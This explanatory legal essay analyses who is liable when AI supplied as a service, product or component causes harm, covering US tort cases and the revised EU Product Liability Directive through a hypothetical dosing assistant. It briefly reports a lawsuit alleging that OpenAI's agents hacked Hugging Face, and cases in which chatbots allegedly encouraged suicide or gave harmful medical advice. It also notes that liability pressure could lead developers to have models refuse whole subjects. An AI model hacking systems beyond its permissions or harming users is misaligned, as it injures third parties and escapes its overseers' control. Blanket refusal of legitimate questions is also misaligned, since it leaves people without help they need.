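# Who is liable for harm from AI supplied as a service, a product or a component

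## How AI is supplied and how liability law divides products, services and components

Liability law determines who must pay when one party injures another. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes the injury, several firms may have contributed to it. The developer trained the model, the large mathematical function that turns a user's input into an answer. The deployer used the model in its own application, device or business. A modifier may have changed the model after release, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud host and the user to the parties who may share responsibility.

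Judges and legislators made most of the law that determines which of these parties is liable long before such models existed. In the United States, it is chiefly tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges develop case by case and which differs from state to state. The European Union has a newer law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products (the Directive), which covers products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. Under both, liability depends largely on whether a firm supplied a product, a service or a component, which is a physical or digital item built into or connected with another product. A developer can supply the same model in any of these forms.

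Suppose a medication assistant that relies on a developer's model gives a patient the wrong dose, causing an injury worth €200,000. The deployer has €50,000, and its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability to it at €12,000. If the patient can claim only against the deployer, she collects at most €62,000, which is the deployer's €50,000 plus the €12,000 it can recover from the developer. She bears the remaining loss of at least €138,000. If she can claim directly against the developer, and the developer is solvent, she may recover the full €200,000, so what the developer pays for the same error can range from nothing to €200,000.

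### Five ways of supplying one model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access to AI models, from those nobody outside the company can use to those anyone can download. Much of the scale concerns the weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and needs to work. For liability, it helps to separate five arrangements, including building the model into a device, which has no place of its own on that scale.

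| Form of supply | Who runs the model | Who can update it | Who can see how people use it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own hosted app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| API access | Developer; the deployer runs the application around it | Developer; the deployer changes its own application and instructions | Developer sees the requests, deployer sees the users | Developer, by cutting off access; the deployer can close its application |
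| Model embedded in a device | The device, or a server that it contacts | Usually the device maker, with new versions from the developer | Device maker, if the device reports back | Device maker, by update or recall |
| Open weights | Whoever downloads them | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, and sometimes a hosting platform | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Use only inside the developer's company | Developer | Developer | Developer alone | Developer |

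An API is a connection through which other firms' software sends requests to a model running on the developer's servers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes that the developer can watch for suspicious requests, demand proof of age or profession, and revoke a deployer's access, including access to versions the deployer has fine-tuned through the API. He calls these safeguards "decidedly imperfect", but they still give the developer some control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that when only selected deployers can use a hosted API, the provider can easily update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. So if the medication assistant runs through an API, the developer can correct the dosing error for all its customers at once, while the deployer wrote the instructions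 and knows that the users are patients. If the developer offers the assistant in its own app, there is no separate deployer, so the €50,000 and the €12,000 are no longer part of the case and the patient has only one firm to claim against.

The assistant could also be built into a pill dispenser. If the model runs on the dispenser's own chip, the developer probably sees nothing of its use and depends on the device maker to install a correction. If the dispenser sends each question to the developer's servers, the arrangement is API access through a physical device. The patient cannot tell which arrangement is in use. The device maker is the deployer here, with its €50,000 and its capped contract.

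Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that downloadable models are hard to track and that users can more easily disable their content filters. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but copies survive elsewhere and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), checking customers and monitoring use therefore shifts to distribution platforms and deployers. Open release also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model and a deployer can keep its patients' data on its own machines. In this version of the case, the deployer has downloaded the model, perhaps fine-tuned it on pharmacy records, and may never have dealt with the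 developer. A public licence replaces the negotiated contract and its €12,000 cap.

In the last arrangement, the developer keeps the model for its own use, which Ramakrishnan says is mostly to speed up its own AI research. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use their models internally, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use escapes the public scrutiny that pushes companies to repair released systems. Internal use can still harm outsiders. Suppose the developer's staff clinic uses the assistant and gives a visiting contractor the wrong dose. There is no deployer and no cap on liability, and nobody has sold or distributed anything. A developer's responsibility for its agents is already being disputed in court. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*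 (2026) reports a suit over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the plaintiff holds OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct and that OpenAI calls the suit without merit.

A developer can supply the same model in more than one way. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI offered both through its hosted app DreamStudio and as a direct download. A court therefore has to classify the particular act of supply that led to the injury, rather than the model itself.

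### Carelessness, defects and broken promises

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress the breadth of the duty of care, which everyone owes to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes limit the duty, but the duty does not come from a contract. This matters to the patient, who has probably never signed anything with the developer.

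She must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If the developer skipped a test on dosing questions, she has to show that the test would have changed the outcome. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that opaque models make causation very hard to prove, and favours strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the burden of proving causation where it would otherwise bar a whole class of deserving claimants, especially when the carelessness is clear.

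Product liability is the set of rules that make manufacturers and sellers answer for harm caused by defective products. The inquiry moves from the firm's conduct to the thing it sold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains, and a claimant can rely on three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular item, such as a corrupted model file in one batch of pill dispensers.
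- A design defect is present in every copy. A model that confuses milligrams with micrograms would have one.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions, for instance about a known weakness with children's doses.

In American law, every business in the chain of distribution, including the manufacturer and the retailer, can be liable for a defective product.

Contract claims rest on what the parties promised each other, and they also depend on how the AI is classified. Fortnow and Kim, a computer scientist and a law professor, explain that if an AI program counts as a good, the American law on sales of goods can apply, but if it counts as a service, the provider's terms of service will probably govern. The provider's own terms also govern when a program is licensed rather than sold. These terms tend to be one-sided. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability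 Work*, a newsletter essay, describes software that firms offer "as is", disclaiming all liability in terms that consumers have little or no power to negotiate.

When two firms are liable for one injury, the law must also determine how much the victim can claim from each. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the whole loss from either firm, and the firm that pays has recourse, a right to recover money from the other. Suppose a patient loses €200,000, a jury puts 70% of the fault on the deployer and 30% on the developer, and the deployer can pay only €50,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can claim all €200,000 from the developer, which can then recover at most €50,000 from the deployer. If each firm owes only its own share, the developer pays €60,000, the deployer pays €50,000 of the €140,000 it owes, and the patient receives €110,000. Under an intermediate rule,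 a party is liable for the whole loss only if its share of fault passes a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, used a version with a 51% threshold, under which this developer would owe only €60,000. The same paper notes that Colorado's 2026 AI law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, though only in certain discrimination suits.

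These rules mostly exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from an injury to a person or damage to property. The patient's lost wages follow from her injury, so they count as part of it. A pharmacy that loses a week's sales because the assistant is offline has suffered pure economic loss, and in American law it will usually have to rely on its contract, which caps what it can recover. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change the law by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

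### What the label changes

A service provider is normally liable only if it was careless, while a manufacturer may be liable for a defect even if it was careful. Suppose the developer tested its model as thoroughly as anyone in the industry, and the model still confused milligrams with micrograms. If the developer supplied a service, it has a strong defence, and the patient must seek compensation from the deployer. If it supplied a product or a defective component of one, she may be able to recover the full €200,000 from the developer.

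According to the Congressional Research Service, many American courts long limited product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software faults as failures of a service or as harm from ideas, where strict liability would threaten free speech. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues noted an exception for software built into a physical product, which would cover the pill dispenser. Some courts have since changed their approach, and one has let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's developer and against Google as the maker of its component model. The Directive settles the question by classing software as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains.

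Strict product liability is closer to negligence than its name suggests. American courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and Ramakrishnan regards that test, like the one for warnings, as close to negligence in substance. In a negligence case, meanwhile, a court may infer fault from the event itself. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. Similar reasoning might help the patient with a thousandfold overdose, whether the court treats the AI as a product or a service.

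Unlike negligence, product liability applies only where somebody has sold or distributed a product. The staff clinic in the internal version of the case has done neither. Ramakrishnan thinks an open release without commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside product liability too. In both situations the developer still owes reasonable care, so a favourable classification reduces its exposure to liability but does not eliminate it.

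### Liability arbitrage

Liability arbitrage means choosing the legal form in which to supply something so as to bear less liability for the same risk. The idea comes from regulatory arbitrage, which Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. In his example, an investor wants a share that carries a regulatory cost, but instead takes an economically equivalent derivative position that avoids the cost. A developer would be doing the same with injury claims if it moved its dosing model from a device to a server only so that a court would treat it as a service.

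Developers often choose structures that shift liability for reasons unrelated to liability. A developer may offer a model through an API so that it can charge per request and block misuse. It may release the weights to win users, or to give away something that complements the products it sells. It may keep a model in-house because release looks too dangerous. Calling any of these choices arbitrage requires evidence that the developer would have chosen differently if every form of supply carried the same liability, and outsiders seldom have the documents to show that.

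Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the model was open than if an API had logged the requests. This gives the developer a liability reason to prefer open release, even though it is riskier. Developers may not act on that motive, however, because restructuring has its own costs and obstacles. A 2019 blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law cites earlier work that counts transaction costs and professional, ethical and political constraints among the limits on regulatory arbitrage.

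The patient's €138,000 loss goes unpaid whether or not the structure was chosen to avoid liability. A provision aimed at deliberate avoidance would therefore leave the same loss unpaid when the structure was chosen for other reasons.

### The order of the questions

A judge with the medication case on the desk can take it in this order, because each answer narrows the next.

1. Through which of the five arrangements did the model reach the patient, and did anyone sell or distribute it?
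2. Does the applicable law treat what each firm supplied as a product, a service or a component?
3. Was the wrong dose the result of a defect, of carelessness or of both, and did the fault lie in the original model, in a later modification or in the deployer's application?
4. Is the loss a physical injury, or is it purely economic?
5. Which firms are liable to the patient, and does each owe the whole €200,000 or only a share?
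6. Does the €12,000 cap affect only the deployer's claim against the developer, or can it also limit the patient's?
7. Which of the liable firms has the money or insurance to pay, given that the deployer has €50,000?

Someone drafting a rule also has to consider whether the developer ends up paying enough to give it a financial reason to check the next model's doses.

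## Deciding whether hosted AI is a product or a service in American courts

The hosted app is the hardest of the five forms of supply to classify, because the user receives only answers on a screen. American courts have no single rule for it, but most start from the same definition.

### The Restatement's definition and its gaps

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes Restatements, which summarise judge-made law. Courts often follow these summaries but are not bound by them. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, also qualify when their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible property. Services do not qualify, even when provided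 commercially.

A hosted model is not tangible, so the patient in the medication case has to argue by analogy. The Restatement's explanatory comments give her some analogies to use, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed at length in its *Order granting and denying in part* (2023). Most courts treat electricity as a product once it passes the customer's meter. The Restatement does not settle whether software is a product. It notes that scholars had long wanted to count software as one, and that the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales, treats mass-marketed software as goods and bespoke software as a service. Professional help, such as medical or legal advice, is a service.

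The medication assistant resembles all of these a little. Thousands of people use the same version, like off-the-shelf software, but it also does part of a pharmacist's job. The comment on bespoke software also leaves room for liability arbitrage. A developer that adapts its model to each hospital could say it supplies a custom service, even though the underlying model, and any error in it, would be the same for every customer.

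Sometimes state law settles the question before a court needs to draw any analogy. In the Californian litigation, both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability claims, and that Ohio's statute covers only tangible products. A patient suing under Ohio law would probably have to prove that the developer was careless, however courts in Florida or California classify chatbots.

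### Mushroom books, flight charts and platforms

Defendants most readily cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify safe wild mushrooms, and they sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that the physical book could be a product but the ideas and expression in it could not. The court worried that strict liability for ideas would make authors and publishers afraid to publish.

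Earlier decisions had held chart makers strictly liable for errors in aeronautical charts. The court distinguished them by calling such charts technical tools, which pilots use much as they would use a compass, and comparing the mushroom book to a text about how to use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The Restatement shows little enthusiasm for the chart cases and suggests that a false chart is better treated as a misrepresentation. The Northern District of California explained the chart cases by the kind of error involved, since a wrong depth on a nautical chart is unambiguous and a captain in fog has to rely on it.

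Later courts applied the rule about ideas to digital media. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of children killed in a school shooting sued the makers of games, films and internet material that the 14-year-old gunman had consumed. The Sixth Circuit held that the communicative content of these materials was not a product.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved something closer to an AI model. New Jersey courts used a risk-assessment algorithm to help decide whom to release before trial, and a man released with its help killed the plaintiff's son. In an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, the Third Circuit held that the algorithm was not a product because nobody distributed it commercially and because it was neither tangible nor remotely analogous to something tangible. The first reason would not protect a developer that charges for a medication app, but the second would help considerably,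 because a dose recommendation is also the output of a formula. However, the opinion is not binding precedent, and the plaintiff had not contested the point about distribution.

In another group of cases, courts classified whole platforms as services. In *Jackson v. Airbnb* (2022), a teenager staying at an Airbnb property shot and killed another person, and the victim's mother sued Airbnb, claiming among other things that its product was defective. The court found Airbnb "more akin to a service than a product". Federal courts in Washington State reached the same result for an online strategy game and for software that a jail used to monitor prisoners' medical conditions. From the patient's point of view, the jail software closely resembles the medication assistant. The Northern District of California reviewed these decisions and found hardly any reasoning in them, perhaps because the parties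 had not argued the point or the answer had looked obvious. The decisions therefore give a judge little help in deciding whether the service label fits, though they show how often defendants have won on it.

### Sorting an app by its features

That review was part of a November 2023 ruling on consolidated suits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had designed their platforms to addict minors, who suffered anxiety, depression and self-harm. The companies called their platforms services, while the plaintiffs called them products. The court refused to classify the platforms as a whole.

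It quickly dismissed most of the general arguments. Hiring "product managers" does not turn a company's platform into a product. Vibrations and sounds come from the phone, so they do not make the app tangible. Downloading an app is not much like buying a container in a shop, partly because people can reach the same platforms through a web browser.

For each alleged defect, the court looked for a physical object with a comparable function and checked whether the complaint concerned how a feature worked or the ideas users met through it. The claim about missing parental controls survived easily, since prescription medicine bottles have child-resistant locks. The court compared limits on screen time to timers and alarms. Account deletion at first seemed like closing a bank account, which is a service, but users did it without an employee's help. The failure to label edited photographs was a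 closer question because a label relates to content. The court let that claim proceed too, reasoning that a label guides the viewer without altering the picture.

The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which defence lawyers write, contrasts this method with decisions that treat an entire app as the product. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a Florida federal magistrate judge concluded that a dating app was a product, based on how the company had designed, marketed and made money from it. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida state court held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a person hit by a distracted Lyft driver. *Brookes* carries some weight because the court had a full factual record. *Grindr* carries less because it was only a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before the district judge adopted it. However, a California trial court ruled in 2020 that Uber's app was not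 a product, partly because passengers used it to obtain a service, namely a ride.

Defendants can attack the feature-by-feature method because nobody buys an age check or a deletion button separately, and a court that divides software finely enough can find a physical counterpart for almost any function. The method's advantage is that it matters less how the developer delivers the software. A missing dose limit has the same physical counterparts whether the patient downloads the app or opens a web page, so the developer gains little by switching.

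### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character A.I. lets people talk with chatbots that imitate fictional figures, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, at 14, when app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

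The company argued that it provided a service. Florida follows the older *Restatement (Second)*, which does not define a product, so the court looked at what other courts had done and at the difference between a medium and the ideas it carries. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, namely what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Others concerned what the court treated as design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering and typing pauses.

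The court held that the app was a product to the extent that the plaintiff's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

This reasoning favors plaintiffs. Every sentence a language model produces depends on its design, so almost any harmful answer is "only possible" because of some design choice. In an earlier case about a Netflix series that depicted suicide, the Northern District of California had held that the claim concerned content because there would have been no claim without the content. The two tests can give opposite answers for the same chatbot. Neither court needed to decide which test should govern a machine that generates its own content, since Netflix had streamed a finished show and Garcia had alleged plenty of defects in the app around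 the model.

*Garcia* is also a limited guide to liability because the court was ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case before anyone presents evidence. The judge therefore had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The court, the Middle District of Florida, let the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices go forward, along with a claim against Google as the supplier of a component, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The threshold at that stage can be very low. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge's tentative ruling accepted the bare allegation that the Uber app was a product and left the proof for later.

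The court refused the company an early appeal, as the National Law Review reports, and the parties then settled. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by a law firm that advises defendants, points out that this left the question of product status open. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that interim victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), practising lawyers, describe a "switch in mindset from service to product". That description is too strong for one trial court's ruling on untested allegations, but other judges can borrow the court's argument, and plaintiffs have drafted their complaints to fit it.

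### Where the cases stood in 2026

The most important trial so far concerned social media, and the plaintiff won it without relying on strict product liability. In October 2023, in a group of California state cases running parallel to the federal litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl sided with the companies on whether their platforms were products and rejected the product liability claims, but she let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, both in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users, towards a young woman who had used the platforms heavily since childhood.

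The suits over ChatGPT have not reached that point. In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge grouped a series of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame the chatbot for their son's death. Their amended complaint alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would remove only the two strict liability claims. The February order also paused challenges to the complaints, the stage at which a court would normally first consider whether ChatGPT is a product.

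Despite the name of the proceeding, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service. According to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, this argument would be decisive if the court accepted it, but the question of product status remains unsettled. No court appears to have ruled on the argument since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

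A federal court may be the first to decide whether hosted AI is a product or a service. According to Courthouse News, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, even though a related case was pending in state court. The estate's suit also combines strict liability with negligence. State and federal judges could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and until an appeals court intervened, the answer would depend partly on where the plaintiff filed.

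Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. A charge about what a company told the public does not obviously depend on whether the company sold a product or a service, which may be part of the charge's appeal.

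The real dispute closest to the medication case began in July 2026. As Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. His complaint is about the substance of the advice, so a court may have to address the problem that the court in *Garcia* could avoid.

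In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, by contrast, an insurer pleads ChatGPT as a provider of professional services. It alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence when ChatGPT helped a woman reopen a dispute she had already settled. The insurer has good reason to avoid product liability, because its loss is mainly legal costs and therefore purely economic. Plaintiffs could also use this theory against developers in other cases. If a firm argues that its medical chatbot is a service, they could reply that providers of medical services must meet a professional's standard of care, which may be higher than an ordinary company's.

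### The argument over treating software as a product

The argument for strict liability is that the developer is better placed than the patient to prevent the harm and absorb its cost. Sanchez (2026), in a law journal article, gives the goals of product liability as efficient allocation of losses, deterrence and ease of administration. Strict liability for a hosted model would serve the first two. One developer controls every copy and can test the model before release, while the patient cannot inspect it. The developer can also spread the loss across users. If the medication assistant answers ten million questions a year and two of the answers each cause an injury worth €200,000, the total is €400,000, or four cents a question. Users could pay that through the price of the app far more easily than either patient could bear the loss from her own injury.

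Some of the Restatement's supporting notes point to the same conclusion. Under them, courts should consider the public interest in life and health, and the justice of placing the loss on the manufacturer that created the risk and took the profit. Reutiman, writing about books, software and navigation devices before chatbots existed, wanted courts to treat information as a product. He thought the tangibility test was no longer useful and had led courts to distort the definition of a product to reach the results they wanted.

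The opposing case has three main parts, of which the argument from expression is the most established in case law. If a developer is liable for a wrong statement regardless of care, its safest course is to have the model refuse whole subjects. A medication assistant that declines every question about children's doses will never give a wrong dose, but it will be useless to a parent who needs one at night. This concern is real for open-ended conversation but weaker where the developer markets a tool for one technical task, and the chart cases suggest that courts can tell the difference.

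Opponents also object that nobody has agreed what counts as defective software. A jury can judge a car's brakes against their specification, but it has no settled error rate for a language model, whose answers are probabilistic and which can develop new errors when retrained to fix old ones. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal, notes that the Raine family relies on what an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is vague for a general chatbot but workable for an assistant that gives a thousand times the correct dose. The objection would also count against negligence claims, because the jury must then decide what a reasonable developer would have tested, and the industry has no agreed standard for that either.

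The remaining argument is freedom of contract. Software firms can offer cheap or free tools because their terms limit their liability, and customers who want more protection can pay for it. This reasoning suits a deal between a developer and a hospital chain with its own lawyers. It is much weaker for a patient who tapped "accept", and it fails for a child whose parent used the app, because the child never agreed to the terms.

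The case for product status is stronger for a mass-market tool with a narrow purpose than for general conversation. Judges would find that distinction awkward to apply because developers sell the same model for both. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products.

### How much a "service" finding protects the developer

If the court finds that the AI is a service, the patient still has her negligence claim, and a decision from the Middle District of Florida shows how she might establish that the developer owed her a duty. Garcia could not show that the company had custody of her son, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent suicide. The court instead based the duty on the company's release of the app to the public, which had created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. A dosing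 error is an easier case because no deliberate act by the patient comes between the AI's answer and the injury.

Negligence claims can still fail on the question of duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Developers can also cite *Winter*, where the publisher defeated the negligence claim because it had no duty to check the author's facts. The comparison is imperfect because a publisher prints what somebody else wrote, while the developer built the system that produced the dose.

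As a rough illustration, if the patient has a 70% chance of proving a defect and a 50% chance of proving carelessness, the service label cuts her expected recovery on a €200,000 claim from €140,000 to €100,000, saving the developer €40,000 on average. Legal costs can widen the gap, because to prove carelessness she needs the developer's test records and experts who can interpret them. If the defect case costs her €40,000 to bring and the negligence case €90,000, her expected gain falls from €100,000 to €10,000, and many lawyers would decline the negligence case.

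These figures are invented, and the true gap may be smaller, because the risk-benefit test for design defects requires much of the same evidence as negligence. The two theories differ even less on warnings. In Florida, a plaintiff who did not read a warning loses a failure-to-warn claim under either theory, because a better warning would not have changed what happened. If the assistant displayed "confirm this dose with a pharmacist" and the patient scrolled past without reading it, her failure-to-warn claim would fail even if the court treated the assistant as a product.

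### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal defences matter more than the service label in one respect: if they succeed, they can defeat negligence claims too.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In the Ninth Circuit, much depends on whether the company could have met its alleged duty without changing what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Snap could have removed the filter without changing users' posts, so the statute did not protect Snap. In 2023, the Northern District of California applied the same test to claims against social media companies. It allowed claims about age checks and photo filters but barred claims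 about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because those concern publishing other people's material.

This defence is difficult for a chatbot's developer to use because the developer's own model composes the answer. The developer has a better argument if the assistant looks up a dose on another company's website and repeats it accurately. If the assistant finds the right dose but confuses the units, the developer has contributed the harmful part of the answer, and the defence should fail. The National Law Review describes the statute's application to chatbots as unsettled.

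The First Amendment protects speech and the public's right to receive it. In *Garcia*, the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. The judge drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI model. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises this analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and argues that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media.

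The issue is now before another federal court. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports how a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University attack responded to OpenAI's First Amendment argument. Defendants do win some of these early disputes. A California federal court's *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* dismissed a suit against TikTok and YouTube, which had raised both federal defences and argued that the complaint did not state a valid claim.

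### The medication assistant as a hosted app

Suppose the developer offers the medication assistant through its own app and website. A patient types in her prescription, the answer confuses micrograms with milligrams, and she follows it. Her whole claim is against the developer, and her chances of winning depend heavily on how she describes the defect.

| What the patient alleges | Closest authority | Likely treatment |
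|---|---|---|
| The app displays any dose, however large, without a safety limit | Medicine-bottle locks in the 2023 social media ruling | Product |
| The app offers no way to report a dangerous answer | Reporting tools in the 2023 ruling and in *Garcia* | Product |
| The app does not mark its answers as unchecked | Labels on edited photographs in the 2023 ruling | Probably a product, but a closer question |
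| The model converts units wrongly | Chart cases for the patient; *Winter* and *Rodgers* for the developer | Open |
| The advice was wrong | *Winter* | Content, so no product claim |

The missing safety limit is her best allegation because it concerns how the app works, an ordinary pharmacy system provides a physical-world comparison, and the developer could add a limit without restricting what the model says about medicine in general. She would still have to prove that a limit would have caught her dose. That is easy with a thousandfold error, but twice the correct dose might fall within any sensible limit, which would leave her with the allegation about the model itself.

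That allegation is the hardest to classify. The patient will compare the dose to a depth on a chart, because it is a single figure, plainly right or wrong, from a tool that the developer sells for this purpose. The developer will answer that the figure arrived in a paragraph of advice, like the description of a mushroom in a book. The patient has the stronger argument if the app only calculates doses. If she asked a general chatbot during a conversation about her health, the comparison with the mushroom book becomes much stronger, even though the model and the mistake are the same.

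She should therefore plead negligence alongside strict liability, as the Raine family did, and request the developer's records of its unit-conversion tests. If the case reaches a jury, the judge can ask for separate findings on defect and negligence. An appeals court that later decides the app was a service could then set aside the defect finding and uphold the €200,000 award on the negligence finding.

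## Applying the revised EU Product Liability Directive to AI

In the European Union, the patient can skip most of the argument about whether a hosted app is a product, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software among products. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software. She still has to show that her complaint concerns the software rather than mere information, that the software was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of harm the Directive covers. The developer can then raise a short list of defences.

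EU member states must write a directive's rules into their own law, so a patient in Munich would sue under a German statute. The directive's articles contain the rules, and the numbered recitals before them explain what the legislators meant. Courts use the recitals as a guide, although they are not binding. Several of the points that matter most for AI appear only in the recitals.

### Software in any form of supply

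Article 4(1) defines a product as "all movables", including electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as software-as-a-service, and the provider of an AI system is treated as a manufacturer. Software supplied in the course of a commercial activity is covered even when the user pays nothing, so a commercially supplied free chatbot is a product. The Directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a set of slides from a German medical-device association, describes the German bill as also covering both cloud software and software on a device.

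This removes the simplest way for a developer to avoid liability by changing how it supplies AI. A developer that moves its dosing model from the pill dispenser to a server has still supplied software, and the patient has the same claim.

### Services "as such"

The Directive does not apply to "services as such", according to recital 17. But recital 13 includes software-as-a-service, so a company generally cannot avoid the Directive by calling its chatbot a service. The exclusion mainly covers work that people do for other people.

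In an older case, a boy was burned during surgery because the temperature control of a heated mattress failed. The company that made the mattress was a manufacturer, but the hospital had only bought and used it, so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated the hospital as a service provider outside the 1985 directive. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by a set of London barristers, summarises the decision.

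Suppose a telephone pharmacy has a pharmacist read and approve each of the AI assistant's answers before passing it on. The pharmacist's advice is a service, and national law governs claims about it, so adding this review could take the pharmacy's own advice outside the Directive. The assistant remains a product, so the patient can still bring a claim about the software against its manufacturer under the Directive. The manufacturer would probably argue that the pharmacist should have caught the mistake.

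The Directive also brings some digital services back into its scope as parts of products. A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. It counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a German collection of essays on the Directive, describes liability for software as liability for services "through the back door".

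### Wrong advice as defective software or as information

The other limit is that information is not a product under recital 13, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. This limit is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the patient's injury came from a sentence the chatbot displayed.

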